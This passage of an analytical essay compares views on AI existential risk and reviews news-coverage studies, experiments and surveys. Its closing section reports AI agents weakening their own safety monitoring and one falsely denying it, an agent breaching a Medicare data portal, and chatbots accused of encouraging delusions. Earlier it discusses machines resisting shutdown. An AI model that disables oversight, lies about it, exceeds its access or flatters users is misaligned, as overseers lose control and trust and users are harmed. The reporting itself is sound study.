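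The off-switch game doesn't help here, because its machine defers to the user, and in this case the user is the problem. Russell seems to see this, because he now proposes that a machine should put humanity's interests ahead of the individual user's when it lacks information. That is sensible, but humanity's interests are much harder to learn than whether one woman wants to change her flight.

### Li's ranking, and how it has hardened

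Fei-Fei Li's disagreement with this case was at first about priorities, as she explained on Science Friday. She ranked the risks in much the same way in MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* (November 2023), when responding to Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who fears that AI could pose an existential risk. She respected his concern but put misinformation, job disruption, bias and invasions of privacy ahead of it. Someone could agree with that ranking and still think the existential danger is real.

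She went further in 2024, when she told a Bloomberg conference that the risk of human extinction was "blown out of control" and belonged to science fiction. Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* reports that she considers it unlikely. She still saw nothing wrong with thinking about the risk. In PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), a Firing Line interview, she called the idea that AI would end humanity hyperbole and a poor starting point for policy. She objected just as much to people who think AI can do no wrong.

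By August 2026 she had adopted the distraction claim. *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (小小, 2026), a Chinese account of another Bloomberg interview, reports her view that Silicon Valley's stories about extinction and machines ruling over people draw attention away from real policy work. The headline on her Guardian interview, "more concerned about the risks that are here and now", therefore no longer covers her whole view. Even so, calling a risk unlikely and overhyped is not the same as saying it is zero.

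Li differs from Russell mainly on regulation. She would leave basic research free and regulate products as they get close to consumers, one application at a time. For example, the existing regulator for medicines can update its rules for AI. She told PBS that when early cars killed people, nobody shut down Ford or General Motors, and society brought in seat belts and speed limits instead.

Li compares AI to cars, which went on sale first and became safer after accidents, while Russell compares it to aircraft, which must be certified before they can carry passengers. Li's approach works well when people survive the early accidents and can learn from them, which is true of biased software and probably of most misinformation. But Russell argues that a capable machine, unlike a car, could have a reason to prevent people from stopping it. If he is right, people might not get to learn from the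 first serious accident. Li's comparisons with cars and fire assume that he is wrong about this without showing it.

### Li and Crawford on corporate power

Like Crawford, Li worries about the power of large technology companies, but her complaint is mainly that universities can no longer keep up. She told MIT Technology Review that a single large model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which shuts academics out. She wants the American government to fund public computing power and laboratories modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

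Crawford objects to what the industry takes from miners, data workers and everyone whose photographs end up in a training set. Li wants more people to have a share in building AI, but Crawford's criticism would apply to much of what they built, because even a public laboratory would need the same lithium and labelled images. Li accepts some of this criticism. ImageNet, the labelled collection of pictures that established her reputation, contained biased and harmful material, and she says outsiders had to point out its faults.

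The two women's views are closer on who benefits from AI. In Issues in Science and Technology's *AI is a tool, and its values are human values* (2024), Li said that higher productivity doesn't automatically lead to shared prosperity, and that when she feels low about the future, it is because of people, including their "power and money play". She repeated the point about prosperity in a podcast interview in 虎嗅网's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026), where she also worried about deepfakes and teachers the technology is leaving behind.

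Li has her own stake in the industry. She co-founded an AI company, World Labs, in 2024, and in September 2026 the chip maker AMD announced that it would buy World Labs for about $8.2 billion in shares and make her AMD's chief scientist. To be consistent, critics who discount extinction warnings from chief executives should also discount reassurance from a founder. They should discount Li's only slightly, though, because she ranked the risks this way before the company existed.

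### Kurzweil's optimism

Ray Kurzweil accepts more of Russell's premises than Li does. He has long predicted that AI will reach human level by 2029, and he expects people to merge with it and multiply their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

He doesn't deny that this is dangerous. In a 2014 essay for Time magazine, he argued that the danger was manageable, partly because AI was already in the hands of one or two billion people and no single group controlled it. He was encouraged by the safety guidelines for genetic engineering that biologists had drawn up in 1975. He declined to sign the pause letter in 2023 because he thought its threshold was too vague and expected anyone who paused to fall behind those who didn't. He said there were more targeted ways to meet the signatories' safety concerns.

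Russell's warning about open-weight models counters the first of these arguments. Wide distribution protects people against one company or government taking over, but it also gives the one user in a billion who wants to make a biological weapon the tools to do so.

Kurzweil's deeper answer is that people will merge with AI, which would leave no separate machine to lose control to. But he expects machines to reach human level in 2029 and the technology for connecting brains to them to arrive only in the 2030s. For at least some years, very capable machines would exist alongside people who hadn't merged with them, and Russell's argument would apply in full. Even after merging, somebody would have to choose the objectives of the part of the mind that runs in a data centre.

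Kurzweil and Russell both expect machines to surpass us, but it would be a mistake to group them together. Russell concludes that companies should have to prove their systems safe before that happens, while Kurzweil is looking forward to 2045. A newspaper that interviewed Li as a sceptic and Kurzweil as a believer would still not have shown its readers anyone who expects superintelligence and fears it.

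## What studies of news, readers and researchers show

Both sides of this debate make claims about what newspapers print. Researchers can check these claims through content analysis, coding many texts by fixed rules and counting what they contain. Judging by these counts, existential risk seems to take up a smaller share of AI news than the public quarrel about it would suggest.

### What British newspapers cover

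The most recent British figures come from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which draws on online news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to pick out the articles that described harm from AI, summarise each harm and assign it to one of seven categories. The British sample contains 2,114 articles, 803 of them from the Guardian.

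| Category | Share of British articles |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as fraud, propaganda and weapons | 38.0% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.8% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 21.2% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 18.9% |
| Misinformation | 18.4% |
| Privacy and security | 15.4% |
| Human-computer interaction, such as overreliance | 10.9% |

Existential risk has no category of its own. Stories about an AI that pursues its own goals fall under "AI system safety", along with stories about chatbots that make mistakes and systems that nobody can explain. The category's 18.9% share is therefore a rough upper limit on the share of stories about losing control of AI, and the true share could be much lower. In the American sample, left-leaning outlets' stories in this category covered problems like ChatGPT's weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets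 wrote about human extinction.

The model's sorting agreed well with the researchers' coding of 300 harms. The selection of articles is a bigger worry. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they had found across the six countries, because the rest were missing or behind paywalls. The Guardian makes up 38% of the British sample, possibly because it is free to read, but the researchers give no separate percentages for it. Their method also counts a passing mention of extinction the same as a whole article about it.

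The British percentages add up to about 160, so the average article covered about 1.6 of the seven categories. That doesn't show how often existential risk and present-day harms appear in the same story. There were 400 British articles on system safety and 449 on discrimination, and anywhere from none to all 400 of the safety articles could also have covered discrimination. No one seems to have published a count of British stories that cover both existential risk and present-day harms. A count would be useful because an extinction story that also explains biased hiring software does little to distract readers from that problem.

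*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from richer and poorer countries, treats existential risk as a separate category. Societal risks ranked first in the coverage, and existential risks ranked near the bottom.

Vague reporting makes all these counts harder. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorts sentences by the kind of situation their words evoke, and shows that warnings made up a much larger share after ChatGPT's launch. References to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" that didn't name the danger also became more common. One reader might take such a reference to mean extinction, and another deepfakes.

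### Who gets quoted

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) studied eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. *Making Robots Public* (Wolfson College, Cambridge, 2019) lists them as the Guardian, the Telegraph, the Mail, the BBC, HuffPost and the British edition of Wired. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives (Reuters Institute, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*). People from industry made up 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as academics (Reuters Institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*).

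Critics of the extinction debate worry that it takes news coverage away from discrimination and labour. In 2018, product launches already took up most of that space, though left-leaning outlets gave more prominence to ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics. This split may not have lasted. Allaham and colleagues note that Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in British headlines about AI and ChatGPT in 2023.

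The 2018 figures cover all AI news, but at least two pieces of research deal only with existential risk. In a London School of Economics thesis, Horvathova analyses the language of selected British news articles, aiming to identify the idea's main proponents and the power relations behind it. In *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) informally surveyed the coverage by searching a newspaper database in June 2023 for British articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". She found about 200, the earliest from 2007, an average of roughly one a month.

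The same few men keep appearing in them, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and, from 2015, Elon Musk. Ray Kurzweil stops appearing after 2007. Russell appears in 2014, when he co-wrote an Independent article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists warning readers not to dismiss highly intelligent machines as science fiction. So British readers had already read about people who expect and fear superintelligence, even if Corbyn's pieces introduced them to others.

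Nerlich read the articles without fixed coding rules, and her search phrase favours people who talk about existential risk. Her survey gives a fair idea of who speaks in these stories, but it can't show how often reporters asked a critic to respond.

### Whether extinction headlines make readers care less about bias

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 people that tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias or lost jobs.

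The researchers took real headlines and opening lines about AI and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that the items would differ in topic but not in tone. Three groups each saw five items, one group on existential risk, one on immediate risks such as bias, and one on AI's benefits. A control group saw nothing. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

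The extinction headlines somewhat raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the last. The next table shows how the same headlines changed ratings of *immediate* risks, compared with the control group.

| Experiment | Participants | What they rated | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
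| February 2024 | 3,000 Americans | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| May 2024 | As above | Impact | 1 to 10 | -0.42 | 0.051 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 Americans | Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June 2024 | As above | Capability | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| June 2024 | As above | Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
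| June 2024 | As above | Impact | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce a change that large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The only sign of distraction is the drop of 0.42 in May, which just misses significance. It didn't recur in June, when the results made a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But all the June participants were American, so the results couldn't show whether the British half of the May sample had produced the drop.

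The paper's title is therefore slightly stronger than its evidence. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes was also careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

A more serious limitation is that participants read five headlines once and then answered questions about both kinds of risk, which reminded them that biased software exists. Someone whose newspaper replaced its bias stories with extinction stories for a year would get no such reminder, and might stop thinking about bias without deciding that it mattered less. An experiment that lasts a few minutes can't detect this change.

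The June experiment partly repeated the earlier two, but no independent team is known to have repeated any of them. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepts the finding but says it was inappropriate for Hoes to announce it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". The post also points out that the phrase suggests any bias she had was against the people her result helped, which is a reason to trust the result more.

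### Editors, funders and lawmakers

Readers can worry about existential risk and present-day harms at once, but editors, funders and lawmakers have limited space, money and time. Existential risk could distract any of those three groups from bias even if readers stayed just as concerned about it.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, draws the same distinction. It treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence that talk of existential risk doesn't simply distract individuals from present-day harms, but leaves open how such talk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

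Researchers could test whether warnings of extinction distract from present-day harms by counting stories, grants or hearings on algorithmic bias before and after the extinction statement of May 2023. They would have to decide what counts as distraction, because coverage of AI has grown so much that the number of stories about bias could have doubled while their share fell. That would probably please someone who wants the public to be informed, but perhaps not someone competing for a minister's attention.

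They would also have to show that talk of extinction caused the change. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the argument that such talk distracts by increasing hype and investment. They suggest a simpler explanation: ChatGPT attracted the interest and money, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. They agree that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms, but question whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

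According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, although it didn't rule out catastrophe. This was one chamber's view of priorities, and it doesn't show how Parliament actually spent its time.

Concern does not always lead to action, which complicates the hope that extinction headlines might draw new people into AI policy. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), talking to the public directly about extinction is unlikely to build the civil society movement that its proposals need. If that is right, a headline can raise someone's rating by a quarter of a point without leading her to act, for example by writing to her MP.

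### How separately the two communities work

Published papers give some idea of where research effort goes. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and a language model to search 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found 6,442 about AI safety or AI ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609, or 9.5%, matched both.

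So the two fields are almost the same size at these conferences. This counts against the idea that safety has deprived ethics of researchers, though nobody knows how large ethics would have been without safety.

Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. It would be about 50% if authors on each side had picked their partners at random, so the divide is real. However, 51% of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers are "mixed", meaning that their work matched keywords from both lists. The published percentages for safety, ethics and the whole network fit together exactly if the calculation leaves out these mixed authors, which would make the network look more divided than it is.

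The keywords may overstate how many authors work in both fields. "Explainability" is on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a researcher who uses both words for much the same thing could be counted in both.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the safety and ethics communities, which they take as a sign of fragility. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of the concentration seems to come from how scientists collaborate in general.

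They also measured the share of author pairs linked by a chain of at most five collaborations. Such chains linked 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers, 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each side, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

Co-authorship doesn't show who reads whom or why people work apart. Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction claim is one of the tensions behind the separation, but they don't test this. People with different training might publish separately even if they agreed.

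The size of the gap also depends on what counts as safety research. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers from a search they completed on 1 November 2023. They sorted the papers into eight groups by the risk each addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as software that fails when someone has corrupted its input or mislabelled its training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, and only some of its papers were directly about existential risk.

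Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than existential risk, partly because of how they searched. They looked mainly in databases of peer-reviewed work for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", which would find work by many engineers who have never considered themselves part of the AI safety community. They acknowledge that their review leaves out the online forums where some of that community discusses its work, and that it may miss important preprints. They show that much useful safety research doesn't depend on believing AI could cause human extinction, but not that the people who signed the extinction statement work mainly on problems such as mislabelled data.

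### What worries AI researchers

Most AI researchers don't seem to fit neatly into either community. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a University College London survey that asked researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. Existential risk came up in 3.4% of the 3,718 answers, which she presents as a corrective to media hype.

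But only 4.5% mentioned bias. The question was about people's biggest worry, so the answers don't measure their other worries. If the first figure meant that researchers aren't concerned about extinction, the second would mean that they are hardly more concerned about discrimination, and few people would conclude that. Another 4.0% named alignment and control, and some of them may well have had catastrophe in mind.

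*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey in which 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24, the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities in AI systems each got 21.6%. Existential risk presumably lost some votes from people who expect it after 2030.

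Malicious use also came first in Karanam's survey and in the British newspapers. It falls on both sides of the debate, since it includes today's voice-cloning scams and the possibility that terrorists might one day design a virus.

### Cases from 2026 that fit both categories

Recent incidents are just as hard to classify. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) describes two cases in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

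This has already happened, so it isn't speculation about future machines. It is also close to what Russell warns about, because an agent that is too persistent about its task can weaken human control without any wish to survive. Two cases don't show how often this happens, or that a more capable agent would do something worse.

Another OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A researcher using Allaham and colleagues' categories could classify the breach under privacy or system safety, but either category alone would leave out the other aspect.

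The lawsuits over chatbots seem to concern present-day harm. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading" protections for different ages.

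None of these allegations involves a superhuman machine. But if ChatGPT did encourage delusions, one plausible cause is that companies train chatbots to please people, a practice Russell complains about. A chatbot that agrees with a deluded user may be doing what its training rewarded, which would make it a small example of a machine pursuing the wrong objective. Requiring companies to test for this before release would help protect such users and be a modest start on the certification Russell wants.
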